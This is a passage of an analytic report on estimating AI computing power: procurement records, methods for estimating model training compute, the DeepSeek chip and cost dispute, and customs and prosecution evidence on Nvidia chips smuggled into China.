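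Definitions can change the total even within one country. Stanford HAI's total of $3.9 billion for US public AI contracts from 2013 to 2024 is about seven times CSET's figure. Some of the difference comes from the later years, when spending was growing quickly, but CSET also says its figure probably undercounts federal purchases.

Missing prices can also make spending comparisons misleading. CSET found 54 contracts with DataRobot, a company that sells tools for building AI models. The Department of Defense had twice as many of these contracts as the Department of Homeland Security but was less likely to disclose their value. Homeland Security's reported spending was seven times as high, so ranking the two departments by reported spending could easily put them in the wrong order.

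### Why cloud contracts reveal less

A hardware tender usually gives a model and quantity because the buyer wants a particular machine, but a cloud contract may give only a spending limit and a list of services. In one of the largest US examples, the Department of Defense chose Google, Oracle, Microsoft and Amazon to share a cloud contract worth up to $9 billion. That limit doesn't show how much each company will earn, or how much of the computing will be for AI rather than for storing files.

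The supplier's name doesn't always show whose technology a contract involves. CSET found 827 US contracts that mention Microsoft's Azure cloud service in the title or description, but any contractor can use Azure for government work. A search for contracts awarded to Microsoft would miss those that went to other companies, and a search for "Azure" would miss any that didn't name the service.

Some rental contracts are more informative. Northwestern Polytechnical's records gave the type of chip, the number of chips and the length of the rental, which is enough to estimate how much computing the university could do. That estimate is difficult when a notice gives only a price. At 10 yuan per chip-hour, a hypothetical budget of 500,000 yuan would pay for 50,000 chip-hours, which could mean eight chips for about 260 days or 500 chips for 100 hours. A cloud provider can also replace its chips or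 move the work to another country without the customer publishing a new contract.

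## Estimating the computing power used to train a model

Contracts for rented computing rarely show what the customer did with it. Analysts can also estimate how many operations a developer used to train a finished model. OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) was one of the first public compilations of such estimates. OpenAI looked at 15 systems and found that the training compute of the largest had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, an increase of more than 300,000-fold.

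OpenAI counted the operations directly if a paper described the model in enough detail. Otherwise it multiplied the number of chips by their speed and the training time, usually assuming that they ran at a third of their peak speed. It aimed to be accurate to within a factor of two or three. OpenAI could use both methods for a few systems. The two methods gave 4.7 × 10^17 and 5.0 × 10^17 FLOP for AlexNet, an influential image classifier from 2012, and the widest gap among the worked examples was a little over 40%. OpenAI also confirmed most of its figures with the researchers who had built the systems, which is much harder now that laboratories keep such details secret.

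Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, compiled data on 123 systems going back to 1952 and found slower growth than OpenAI did. Training compute for most models had doubled every 5.7 months since 2010, or grown 4.3-fold a year. For a group of very large models that began to appear in late 2015, it had doubled every 9.9 months, or grown 2.3-fold a year. OpenAI's rate is equivalent to 11.5-fold growth a year.

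Most of the disagreement came from the choice of systems. OpenAI fitted a single trend to a small sample. Sevilla and colleagues fitted two trends, and acknowledge that they first separated the large models from the rest by intuition. CSET's *AI and Compute*, a policy paper, assumed that OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling had continued roughly unchanged up to GPT-3. But GPT-3, the largest training run of 2020, used only 1.5 times as much compute as the largest of 2017, according to an analysis that Sevilla and colleagues cite. At OpenAI's rate, compute would have grown more than a hundredfold in just two years.

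The 2022 dataset grew into Epoch AI's *AI Models*, a database that an automated search updates every week. It contained more than 3,700 models by November 2026, according to Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*. It omits unannounced models, and many of the models it includes have no compute figure. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) reports that, of the 70 notable models from 2023 that involved a new training run, only 44 had a compute figure.

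### Three methods

A language model consists mainly of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and it reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token, the model uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition, or 2 FLOP. Training then requires working backwards through the model to find out how each parameter should change, which takes about twice as many operations. The total is 6 FLOP per parameter per token:

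training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

If the developer trains on the same text twice, those tokens count twice. Epoch AI's *Estimation* recommends this method when the numbers are available, because it doesn't require a guess about how efficiently the chips ran.

The second method, based on hardware, is the calculation already used for the invented institute's servers. It requires a figure for utilization, the fraction of peak speed that the chips achieve, which is typically 30–50% in large training runs. Peak speed depends on the number format, since chips do arithmetic faster with less precise numbers. For ImageGPT, an image model from 2020, OpenAI disclosed only that training took the equivalent of roughly 2,500 days on one V100, an older Nvidia chip. Epoch AI assumed 16-bit numbers and 30% utilization, which gives 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP. At 50% utilization, the estimate would be 1.35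 × 10^22 FLOP.

When a developer discloses almost nothing about a model, analysts can estimate its training compute from its scores on benchmarks, or standard tests. For each benchmark, they use models whose training compute is public to fit a curve showing how scores rise with compute. They then find the compute at which the curve reaches the score of the model in question, and combine the results from many benchmarks.

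The benchmark method assumes that the undisclosed model gained about as much from each operation as the models used to fit the curve. A developer with better training methods will reach the same score with less compute, so the estimate will be too high. Epoch AI tries to limit this error by comparing models of similar efficiency. It also warns researchers not to use these estimates to study how compute affects benchmark scores, since the estimates are based on an assumed relationship between the two.

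Analysts sometimes also convert a stated cost into chip-hours and then into FLOP. This is the hardware method with an extra assumption, the price of a chip-hour.

### How large the errors can be

Epoch AI gives each model a label that represents a 90% interval, the range it thinks has a 90% chance of containing the true value. The last column shows the interval for each label when the estimate is 10^25 FLOP.

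| Label | Interval | Typical evidence | Range for 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | Within a factor of 3 | The developer's own technical details | 3.3 × 10^24 to 3 × 10^25 |
| Likely | Within a factor of 10 | A detailed leak, or the size of a known data centre | 10^24 to 10^26 |
| Speculative | Within a factor of 31 | Comparison with models of similar ability | 3.2 × 10^23 to 3.1 × 10^26 |

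The label depends on the quality of the evidence as well as the method. A hardware estimate is labeled Confident if the developer reports the chips and the training time, but Epoch AI labels its hardware estimate for GPT-4 Speculative because it relies on secondhand reports. The label also reflects the least certain of three values (compute, parameters and the amount of training data), so the compute estimate may be more certain than its label suggests.

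Even a Confident estimate can be too imprecise to show whether a model exceeds a regulatory threshold. The EU's AI Act uses a threshold of 10^25 FLOP to identify models that pose "systemic risks". For a model with a Confident estimate of 2 × 10^25 FLOP, the interval extends down to about 7 × 10^24, which is below the threshold.

### DeepSeek-V3 calculated twice

DeepSeek disclosed enough about V3, the model on which it built R1, for outsiders to use two methods. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which means that only some of its parameters process any given token. According to DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), it has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula uses the active parameters:

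6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

The report also states that pre-training, the main stage, in which a model learns to predict text, took 2.664 million hours of chip time on H800s. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, put the H800's peak speed at 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers. At that speed, the chips could have performed:

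2.664 million × 3,600 seconds × 9.89 × 10^14 ≈ 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP

Dividing the first result by the second gives a utilization of about 35%, within the normal range for a large run. Mistakenly using all 671 billion parameters in the formula would have given about six times as many operations as the chips could perform at full speed.

The 35% is a simplification, because DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, at which the H800 is faster. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* uses the 8-bit speed of one version of the chip and gets about 23%. DeepSeek didn't specify which version it used, and the faster one would give about 17%. But only part of the training was in 8 bits, as Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* points out, so the 8-bit peak is too high a standard. The formula also leaves out some work. DeepSeek trained V3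 to predict more than one token at a time, which requires extra computation, according to Lockwood's *DeepSeek R1*.

A comparison with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B also makes the hours believable. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) reports that Meta used 30.84 million chip-hours, about 11 times as many as DeepSeek. Llama uses all of its 405 billion parameters for every token, about 11 times as many as V3 uses, and Meta trained it on a similar amount of text, so the formula predicts roughly this gap in hours.

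Some people doubted the figure of 3 × 10^24 FLOP because V3 performed so well. It clearly beat Llama 3 70B, a smaller Meta model that took about twice as much compute to train. Epoch AI attributes the difference to better algorithms. Such differences are the main weakness of the benchmark method. An analyst who estimated V3's training compute from its test scores and a curve based on Llama models would have overestimated it by more than a factor of two.

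The two calculations show only that DeepSeek's numbers are consistent with one another. If DeepSeek had claimed just one million chip-hours for the same model and text, its chips would have needed to run at 92% of their peak 16-bit speed, which would have been hard to believe. Outsiders can also check the number of parameters, because DeepSeek published the model, but they can't count the training tokens the same way. If the company had actually used twice as much text and twice as many hours as it reported, the reported figures would still imply 35% utilization.

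The calculations also cover only a single run, so they can't establish how many chips a company owns. DeepSeek reported using 2,048 H800s, which would take about 54 days to supply 2.664 million GPU-hours. A company could have done this whether it owned only those chips or 50,000.

### The dispute over DeepSeek's chips and spending

After R1's release in January 2025, much of the public argument was about one figure, $5.576 million. DeepSeek had calculated it by multiplying 2.788 million chip-hours, including the shorter stages after pre-training, by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. The company's report said the figure excluded earlier research and experiments. Many people still treated it as the cost of building a leading AI model, and some then accused DeepSeek of hiding its real spending.

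*DeepSeek Debates*, by the chip industry research firm SemiAnalysis, estimated that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, including about 10,000 H800s and about 10,000 H100s. Nvidia could not legally export H100s to China. DeepSeek shared the chips with High-Flyer, the hedge fund run by its founder, and the two companies used them for trading and running models as well as for research and training.

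SemiAnalysis believed that DeepSeek had 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips but rejected claims that they were all H100s. The Hopper generation also includes the H20, which Nvidia designed for China and which has about 15% of the H100's speed. If 30,000 of the chips were H20s and the rest were as fast as H100s, the total would be around 24,500 H100-equivalents. SemiAnalysis referred readers to its own market model for details, so outsiders can't check its numbers as they can check the calculation for V3.

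These estimates don't contradict DeepSeek's report, since the 2,048 chips used for V3 would be about 4% of 50,000. The disagreement was over the unreported H100s. Willison (2025) quotes the technology analyst Ben Thompson, who argued that V3's design makes sense only for a company restricted to H800s, because so much of it compensates for the H800's slower connections between chips. This is good evidence that DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s. It doesn't rule out a separate stock of H100s, though it would be odd for a company to have 10,000 of them available and not use them for its most important model.

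In a September 2025 paper in *Nature*, DeepSeek said that turning V3 into R1 had cost $294,000 and used 512 H800s, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000*. At $2 an hour, that would be 147,000 chip-hours, or about 5% of what V3 had taken. DeepSeek also acknowledged that it had used A100s to prepare a smaller prototype. Nvidia confirmed that the H800s had arrived before US restrictions took effect.

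The *Nature* paper established the basic facts about R1's hardware reasonably well, since Nvidia supported part of the account. It also showed that DeepSeek owned or could use chips that its V3 report hadn't mentioned. DeepSeek still didn't disclose its chip stock or total spending, so SemiAnalysis's estimate couldn't be checked against the true figures. A separate DeepSeek paper on hardware, summarized in *How DeepSeek Did It*, repeated the figure of 2,048 H800s, but this isn't independent confirmation because both figures came from DeepSeek.

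Spending at other companies suggests how much DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure left out. When the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai listed their shares in January 2026, they disclosed their spending on computing for research and development. Denain and Wu estimated that the final training runs of released models accounted for 22.6% of this spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. They estimated 9.6% for OpenAI in 2024, based on press reports of its spending. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and models the companies never released.

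At those shares, a final run costing $5.6 million would imply total research computing costs of roughly $25 million to $58 million. That range is probably too low for DeepSeek because V3 wasn't its only model. The shares are also uncertain. One video model makes up about 40% of MiniMax's estimated training costs, and the 90% interval for that model's cost runs from $5 million to $51 million. Without the video models, MiniMax's share falls from 22.6% to about 12%.

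### Few checks against later disclosures

Estimates can rarely be checked against the true figure, because a company that keeps a number secret at launch has little reason to publish it later. A partial check is possible for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Epoch AI's *Models over 1e25 FLOP* uses benchmark scores to estimate the model's training compute at 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that the model had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train.

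That much computation on H100s would cost about $30 million to $100 million, at prices of $1.50 to $3 per GPU-hour and utilization of 30–50%. Amodei's remark fits the lower half of that range, so the estimate is probably not wrong by a factor of ten. The remark is too vague for a closer check, and the estimate may not be fully independent of the remark, since Epoch AI cites both together.

Epoch AI estimated that training Claude 3.7 Sonnet took 1.1 × 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP, based directly on a statement by Anthropic about the cost. That statement therefore can't be used to check the estimate.

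Errors in one model's estimate can also carry over to another's. Epoch AI puts Claude Opus 4, from 2025, at 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, partly because it was larger than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and almost certainly took more compute to train. If the estimate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet is too high, the one for Opus 4 may be too.

### Reinforcement learning and synthetic data

The formula works best for pre-training, in which developers train the model on a known amount of text. It is less useful for reinforcement learning, which developers apply afterwards to improve the model's reasoning. The model attempts each problem many times, and training reinforces the attempts that score well. Each attempt requires computation even if the developer discards it, and companies seldom publish the number of attempts.

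The hardware method also becomes less accurate because chips usually run less efficiently while a model is generating text. Denain and Wu assume 15–35% utilization for pre-training on H800s. For reinforcement learning, they assume 5–20% in the main text and 1–10% in the appendix. Even an analyst who knew exactly which chips a company had used, and for how long, could therefore be uncertain about the amount of computation by a factor of 20.

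Errors in estimating post-training compute mattered little when reinforcement learning and other post-training took about 1% as much compute as pre-training. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) describes that ratio as typical of most language models before the first reasoning models in September 2024. If an analyst estimates post-training at 1% of pre-training and that figure is ten times too low, the true total is 9% higher than the estimate. If the analyst estimates that the two stages are equal and makes the same error, the true total is 5.5 times the estimate. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers were scaling up post-training tenfold every four months, which would raise it from 1% of pre-training compute to an equal amount in eight months, although it didn't expect such growth to last much longer than a year.

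Synthetic data, or training data generated by another model, makes it unclear which computation an analyst should count. If a company uses a large model to generate examples for a smaller one, the smaller model benefits from computation that the formula leaves out. DeepSeek used output from an R1-series model to help train V3 in reasoning, but its table of V3's costs has no line for that model. The model that generates the data may also belong to a competitor. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of collecting more than 13 million exchanges with Claude to train MiniMax's models, as Denain and Wu note. Epoch AI has left open whether the total for a small model should include the computation used to train a larger model that supplied its data.

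### GPT-4.5, GPT-5 and the closed models of 2026

These problems all affect estimates for OpenAI's recent models. In September 2025 Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5 had probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, the first time a new GPT had used less than its predecessor. Epoch was confident about which model had used more but gave no precise figure for either.

Epoch AI's explanation is that reinforcement learning had become a cheaper way to improve a model. In its rough example, GPT-4.5 might have cost $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train, while newer techniques could achieve similar results with $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of post-training. OpenAI could have applied the techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but that would have taken more time and experiments while competitors were catching up.

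Some independent evidence suggests that GPT-4.5 was very large. Lockwood notes in *GPT 4.5* that OpenAI charged 10 to 15 times as much for it as for GPT-4o, an earlier model, and quotes OpenAI's chief system architect as saying that no single cluster could supply enough computing power to train it. Analysts who estimate the computing power used in a training run from the size of one data centre could therefore underestimate it. Prices are weaker evidence because they also depend on competition and profit margins.

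Extending the trend from earlier models would have greatly overestimated the compute used to train GPT-5. Each earlier generation had used about 100 times as much as the last, which would have put GPT-5 at around 10^27 FLOP, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. Even with the smaller training run, Epoch AI thought that developing GPT-5 had probably taken more compute than developing GPT-4.5 once experiments were included, because projections put OpenAI's spending on research computing at about $9 billion in 2025, up from $5 billion in 2024.

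Before GPT-6 existed, Epoch AI predicted that it would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5, but that forecast can't replace an estimate of the finished model. It is unclear whether anyone has published a well-supported figure for GPT-6 or any other closed frontier model of 2026. If developers withhold parameter counts, the amount of training text and the scale of reinforcement learning, analysts have to rely on leaks, prices and benchmark scores, and their estimates would probably be Speculative.

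Company filings could help, and Denain and Wu expected OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX, which owns xAI, to disclose more about their spending when they went public. Even with an exact annual spending total, an analyst would have to estimate the share spent on final training runs, which has ranged from 9.6% to 22.6% at the three companies studied so far, along with utilization (15–35%) and hourly prices ($1.50 to $3). Together, these ranges make the highest estimate eleven times the lowest. That is only slightly wider than a Confident interval, but the estimate would cover all of a company's final training runs in a year, so the analyst would still have to divide it among the company's models.

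## Customs data and the tracing of smuggled chips

Before October 2022, selling Nvidia A100s to China was ordinary trade, and trade data on chips interested mainly economists. The US export controls introduced that month made the legality of a shipment depend on its destination. Tenders showed that Chinese universities were making small purchases of restricted chips, so analysts used customs data and shipping records to learn how the chips got there and how many had arrived.

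Chip smuggling grew quickly. Grunewald and Fist (2025) note in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* that press reports from 2023 described smugglers moving tens of chips at a time, mostly A100s that could have been old stock. By 2024, brokers were selling hundreds or thousands at a time, mostly H100s.

### What a shipment record contains

A trader who moves goods across a border files a customs declaration. According to the explainer site AI Analytics, a US import record contains a product code, country of origin, port, declared value and quantity. Governments add up these declarations to produce monthly trade statistics. The carrier issues a separate document, called a bill of lading for sea freight and an air waybill for air freight, which names the sender and the recipient.

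Data companies collect and sell shipment records from some countries. Investigators value these records because they contain company names, but coverage is uneven. The US government releases cargo lists for ships but not for aircraft, and expensive chips usually travel by air.

Product codes follow an international system in which each pair of digits makes the category more specific. AI Analytics gives the example of chapter 84 (machinery), heading 8471 (computers) and subheading 8471.30 (laptops). Countries share the first six digits and add their own after that, so an analyst can compare data across countries only at the six-digit level.

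No customs code isolates AI chips. An H100 can cross a border as a bare chip, on a circuit board or inside a server. Each form has a different code, and each code also covers other products. *GPU Market December 2024* (2024), a report from a trade-data vendor, places GPUs mainly under the US code 8473.30.1180, but for international comparisons it has to use 8473.30, which covers all computer parts and accessories. OEC BotMarket's *AI Infrastructure Trade Flows* (2026) uses 8542.31, the code for processors and controllers, as a proxy for AI chips, and counts $304 billion of imports in 2023. Nvidia's data-centre revenue in roughly the same year was $47.5 billion, so most of that trade must have been in other products.

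Broad codes are more useful for national totals. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* describes a database that combines customs records with domestic production data. It estimates that 72% of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself.

### Comparing two countries' records

Mirror data let an analyst check one country's record of a trade flow against its partner's. In an invented example, country M assembles servers and records exporting $40 million worth to country C in one year, while C records importing $100 million worth from M. Lawful trade could account for the entire $60 million gap, even though the gap looks like smuggling.

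| Servers that C recorded as imports from M | How M recorded them | C's value | Reason for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sent directly | $40 million, exported to C | $42 million | C's value includes freight and insurance |
| Sent through a trading hub | $30 million, exported to the hub | $36 million | C credits the country of origin, and the hub's traders added a markup |
| Sent in December, arrived in January | $21 million, in the previous year's exports | $22 million | The two countries counted them in different years, and C added freight |

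Re-exports particularly distort Chinese data. The think tank AEI points out that UN statistics treat Hong Kong and mainland China separately, so a chip shipped from one to the other counts as an export and inflates the world total.

Smuggling may leave no gap between the two countries' statistics. According to Grunewald and Fist, smugglers told reporters that they had labelled shipments as tea or toys. If they used the same false label in both countries, neither country would record the servers and the statistics would match.

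Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that China had recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia had recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI called this pattern consistent with more than $3 billion of chips smuggled through Malaysia. A smuggler would have reason to deceive only Malaysian customs, because Malaysia introduced permits for exporting these chips in 2025, whereas selling them is legal inside China.

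A seizure at Kuala Lumpur's airport shows how two countries' records of the same shipment could differ. *Malaysia seizes servers with advanced AI chips suspected of violating export controls* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that on 15 October 2026 customs officers found 30 servers with advanced AI chips, worth about $12.2 million, falsely declared as electric components and bound for another Asian country. If the servers had got through and the importer had described them correctly, Malaysia would have recorded an export of components and the other country an import of servers.

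Freight and insurance can't explain a sixfold difference in the Malaysian figures, and over two years, timing differences matter only at the beginning and end. It is harder to rule out lawful trade through Hong Kong, or the two customs services using different codes for the same machine. The figures also cover servers in general, not only those with AI chips. The gap is therefore a good reason to investigate the route but a poor measure of how many AI chips passed through it.

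### Why Singapore's share of Nvidia's revenue misled people

Nvidia attributed about $23.7 billion, or 18% of its revenue, to Singapore in its financial year ending in January 2025. Grunewald and Fist treat this as exports to Singapore and argue that the region could hardly have needed so many chips, since all of Southeast Asia had only 300 new AI companies between 2013 and 2024, while Germany had 394. They conclude that a reasonable share of the chips was meant for China.

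Nvidia reported revenue by the country where it sent the bill. If a company's Singapore office paid for servers that went from Taiwan to a data centre in Ohio, the sale counted as Singaporean revenue. Nvidia explained in its annual report that customers used Singapore to centralize their invoices, and that shipments to Singapore came to less than 2% of total revenue. Singapore's government put physical deliveries below 1%. Even using the 2% figure, at least $21 billion of the "Singaporean" revenue was for goods that went elsewhere.

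This doesn't rule out smuggling by buyers with an address in Singapore, because a smuggler can also pay there and take delivery in another country. In early 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers that, according to Grunewald and Fist, contained Nvidia chips and went to Malaysia. Fortune (2025) put the transactions at $390 million. The 18% figure doesn't measure how common such cases were.

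### Shipments through Taiwan, Malaysia and Vietnam

Taiwanese export data are a better guide to where the machines went, because Taiwan's factories assemble many of the world's AI servers. In March 2025 Taiwan exported $1.87 billion of computer systems to Malaysia, 366% more than a year earlier, according to Tom's Hardware. TrendForce's *Malaysia's April NVIDIA GPU Imports Hit Record USD 2.74B* (2025) gives $2.40 billion for the same month, citing the same Taiwanese agency, and $2.74 billion for April. The March figures may differ because of a later revision or a different set of customs codes. TrendForce's headline is also more specific than the data, since "computer systems" doesn't identify whose chips are inside.

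The increase fits smuggling, but it also fits Malaysia's boom in data-centre construction. Buyers also had reason to hurry, because a planned US rule would have limited chip sales to many countries from May 2025. Taiwan's data can't be used to distinguish between these explanations, because they don't track the chips after they reach Malaysia. Malaysia's trade minister told the Financial Times in March 2025 that the US government, which wanted to know where the chips went next, had asked Malaysia to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips.

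Individual shipment records sometimes show where the chips went next. All Eyes on Wagner (2025), a civil society investigation group, found six shipments of A100s and H100s to two Chinese companies through Vietnam and another Asian country, worth $642,060 in total. C4ADS (2026), a US non-profit that investigates illicit trade, found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China from 2023 to 2025.

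One Hong Kong company traded $8.7 million of chips on a single day in March 2025, nearly two-thirds of the C4ADS total, according to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*. Some of the high-value records gave round values and had no entries for weight, freight or insurance. These features suggest false paperwork, but they also make the declared values less reliable. Vietnam has chip-testing plants, which may be an ordinary reason for some of the traffic from Taiwan.

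At $25,000 per chip, $13.4 million would buy about 540 chips. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the trade because it counted only chips that the documents explicitly mentioned. Smugglers who try to hide their chips are unlikely to write "H100" on a declaration, so shipment records have revealed routes better than quantities.

### The estimate of 140,000 chips

The best-known estimate of the total comes from a June 2025 report by Grunewald and Fist for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. They estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. They write in one place that the evidence strongly suggests at least 100,000 and in another that more than 100,000 is "more likely than not", but their model supports only the second, weaker claim.

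Much of the evidence came from newspaper interviews with brokers and buyers. In one case, The Information reported that a Chinese company ordered about 2,400 H100s for $120 million. A Malaysian broker helped it set up a shell company with a website and an email address, then rented space in a data centre to hold the chips in case Nvidia inspected them. The chips went to China some weeks later. Other evidence was much vaguer, such as a Chinese start-up founder's guess that China had more than 100,000 H100s.

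Grunewald and Fist also searched three Chinese websites (Baidu Tieba, JD.com and Taobao) and checked the results by hand. They found 132 listings for restricted chips, 57 for servers and 75 for individual cards. Some sellers on Baidu Tieba said how much stock they had, which averaged about 1,200 chips for those selling servers and 400 for those selling cards. Applying these averages to all the listings gives:

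57 × 1,200 + 75 × 400 = 98,400 chips

This matches the study's estimate that the listings imply a total stock of around 100,000 chips. The calculation assumes that sellers who disclosed their stock were typical and that no two sellers offered the same chips. The second assumption is doubtful because middlemen often advertise chips they haven't bought yet. Grunewald and Fist call the data patchy and likely unreliable. They think some listings were fake and that larger deals bypassed these sites, so they treat the listings mainly as evidence that a market exists.

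CNAS then combined the evidence in a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws a random value for each uncertain input and records the spread of results. The model has two smuggling routes. In one, shell companies buy fairly small numbers of chips from resellers outside China. In the other, smugglers set up working cloud companies as fronts, buy large numbers of chips from server makers or chip companies, and send some on to China.

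The range is so wide because the model multiplies quantities such as the number of sellers and the chips each one sells. A later study by Epoch AI that reused some of the inputs gives 38 to 150 sellers, each moving 204 to 12,000 chips a year. Multiplying the low values gives about 7,800 chips a year, and multiplying the high values gives 1.8 million. The geometric midpoints, about 75 sellers and 1,560 chips, give about 117,000.

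Such a model depends heavily on which brokers the reporters happened to find. Its estimate is too high if they mostly found unusually large ones, and could be too low if the largest schemes avoided brokers altogether. In October 2023, Grunewald and Fist estimated a 50% chance that smugglers would move more than 12,500 chips in 2024. Their central estimate for that year later rose about elevenfold, largely because of what journalists reported in the meantime.

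### Later estimates

*How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, extended the estimate to 2025. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale*, published in April 2026, estimated that chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s had been smuggled by the end of 2025, about a third of China's computing capacity for AI. Epoch AI also converted all three estimates into the same units.

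| Estimate | Period | Median number of chips | Median in H100-equivalents | 90% interval in H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 136,000 | 103,000 | 13,000–599,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 169,000 | 159,000 | 64,000–419,000 |
| ChinaTalk | To the end of 2025 | 378,000 | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | To the end of 2025 | 466,000 | 663,000 | 294,000–1.6 million |

The estimates differ more in H100-equivalents than in the number of chips because Epoch AI assumed that smugglers moved newer models. For 2025, it assumed that about half the chips were from Blackwell, the generation after the H100's, whereas ChinaTalk's estimate included more H100s.

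Epoch AI calculated its total in two ways. The first started from indictments and press investigations about chips that had disappeared from legitimate sales channels. The alleged total was about 282,000 H100-equivalents, but two cases, Super Micro and Megaspeed, made up almost 90% of it. Epoch AI reduced the figure to account for false allegations and chips that never arrived, then increased it for undetected smuggling.

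That last adjustment has the largest effect. If 130,000 H100-equivalents from the known cases reached China and investigators detect 25% of smuggling, the true total is 520,000. The total would be 1.3 million at a detection rate of 10% and about 160,000 at 80%. There is no detection rate for chip smuggling to draw on, so Epoch AI used a median of about 25%, influenced by the rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud.

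The second method estimated sales inside China from the number of dealers and their volumes, much as CNAS had done. The two methods gave medians of 530,000 and 700,000. Epoch AI averaged random draws from both, which narrowed the final range because a high draw from one often offset a low draw from the other. This narrowing would be fully justified only if the two methods' errors were independent, but five of the cases appear in both sets of evidence. The range should therefore probably be wider than 290,000 to 1.6 million.

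The similarity of the three estimates is also weaker support than it looks, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure, Epoch AI borrowed parts of the CNAS model, and all three depend on many of the same newspaper investigations.

The Information later alleged that a network linked to Megaspeed had helped move around 240,000 Nvidia chips worth at least $7.5 billion into China, according to Outlook India's *Restricted AI Chips, Third-Country Routes*. Reuters could not verify the allegation, which would imply a much bigger trade. The alleged total is about half of Epoch AI's median estimate for all smugglers through 2025.

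### What prosecutions have established

By November 2026 the Trump administration had charged 17 people in six chip-smuggling investigations, according to a government statement quoted in dpa-AFX's *US Govt. Confirms Investigating Megaspeed Over Chip Exports*. These cases are the best available check on the estimates, but few of the quantities have been proven.

A plea deal involving Hao Global, a Texas company, provides one of the firmest figures. It covers 1,776 H100s believed to have reached China, less than 0.3% of Epoch AI's median estimate. Two other cases in Epoch AI's list involved 400 A100s and about 1,600 H100s.

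In the largest case, which is still an allegation, prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Super Micro of diverting $2.5 billion of servers to a front company. Epoch AI converts that sum to about 141,000 H100-equivalents. In the indictment, prosecutors explicitly claim only that $510 million of servers, or about 29,000 H100-equivalents at the same conversion rate, reached China in April and May 2025. They suggest that most of the rest went there too, because the front company had nowhere to store or use so many servers.

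If the Super Micro allegations are true, one scheme sent more computing power to China in two months than the low CNAS estimate for all of 2024. This makes large-scale smuggling much easier to believe, though it doesn't disprove the low estimate, which covered an earlier year. The scheme also resembles the second route in the CNAS model, in which a front company buys in bulk.

Analysts can't check the totals directly against prosecutions, which cover only the people whom investigators caught. US authorities can also more easily pursue schemes with a link to the United States. Indictments often give a dollar value, so analysts have to guess the number of chips. Epoch AI lists two groups of servers in Singapore's fraud cases as about 5,600 H100s worth $140 million and 10,000 H100s worth $250 million, which implies the same round price of $25,000 per chip for both.

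Journalists described the method in 2024, before most of these cases became public, in reports on shell companies, false buyers and deliveries through Malaysia. In October 2026 US prosecutors charged the owner of Earthmade Computer with conspiring to smuggle more than $300 million of servers through a similar scheme. According to the indictment, the documents named false users, and one shipment of 27 servers went to Kuala Lumpur before being transferred to a Chinese buyer.

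It is much less clear that anyone used open sources to identify a particular smuggler before the authorities did. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that Super Micro servers were popular on China's black market, but the Commerce Department had put a hold on shipments to the front company long before the indictment became public. The newspaper also relied partly on sources in the trade. There is little public evidence that customs data led to any of these prosecutions, though investigators rarely disclose what first made them suspicious.

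Researchers tracing chips to Russia had an advantage because Ukrainian soldiers recovered Russian military equipment, and investigators could identify the chips inside and work backwards. Grunewald and Fist point out that nobody in China has a similar incentive to collect and publish such evidence.

### Megaspeed's records

Company records raised doubts about who controlled Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company now on the Entity List. It began in 2015 as 7Road International and changed its name in March 2023, according to ABP Live's *Megaspeed And The High-Stakes Battle To Get Nvidia's Advanced Chips Into China*. Shilov, in *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*, traces it to 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud company with state investors. C4ADS found that Megaspeed had a complicated ownership structure and that its ultimate owners may have ties to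 China. If it had a Chinese parent, the US controls already covered its purchases.

Bloomberg reported, based on import records, that Megaspeed imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2023 and November 2025, containing at least 136,000 GPUs. Nvidia had catalogued the equivalent of about 86,000 GPUs at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI based its Megaspeed figure on the difference of about 50,000.

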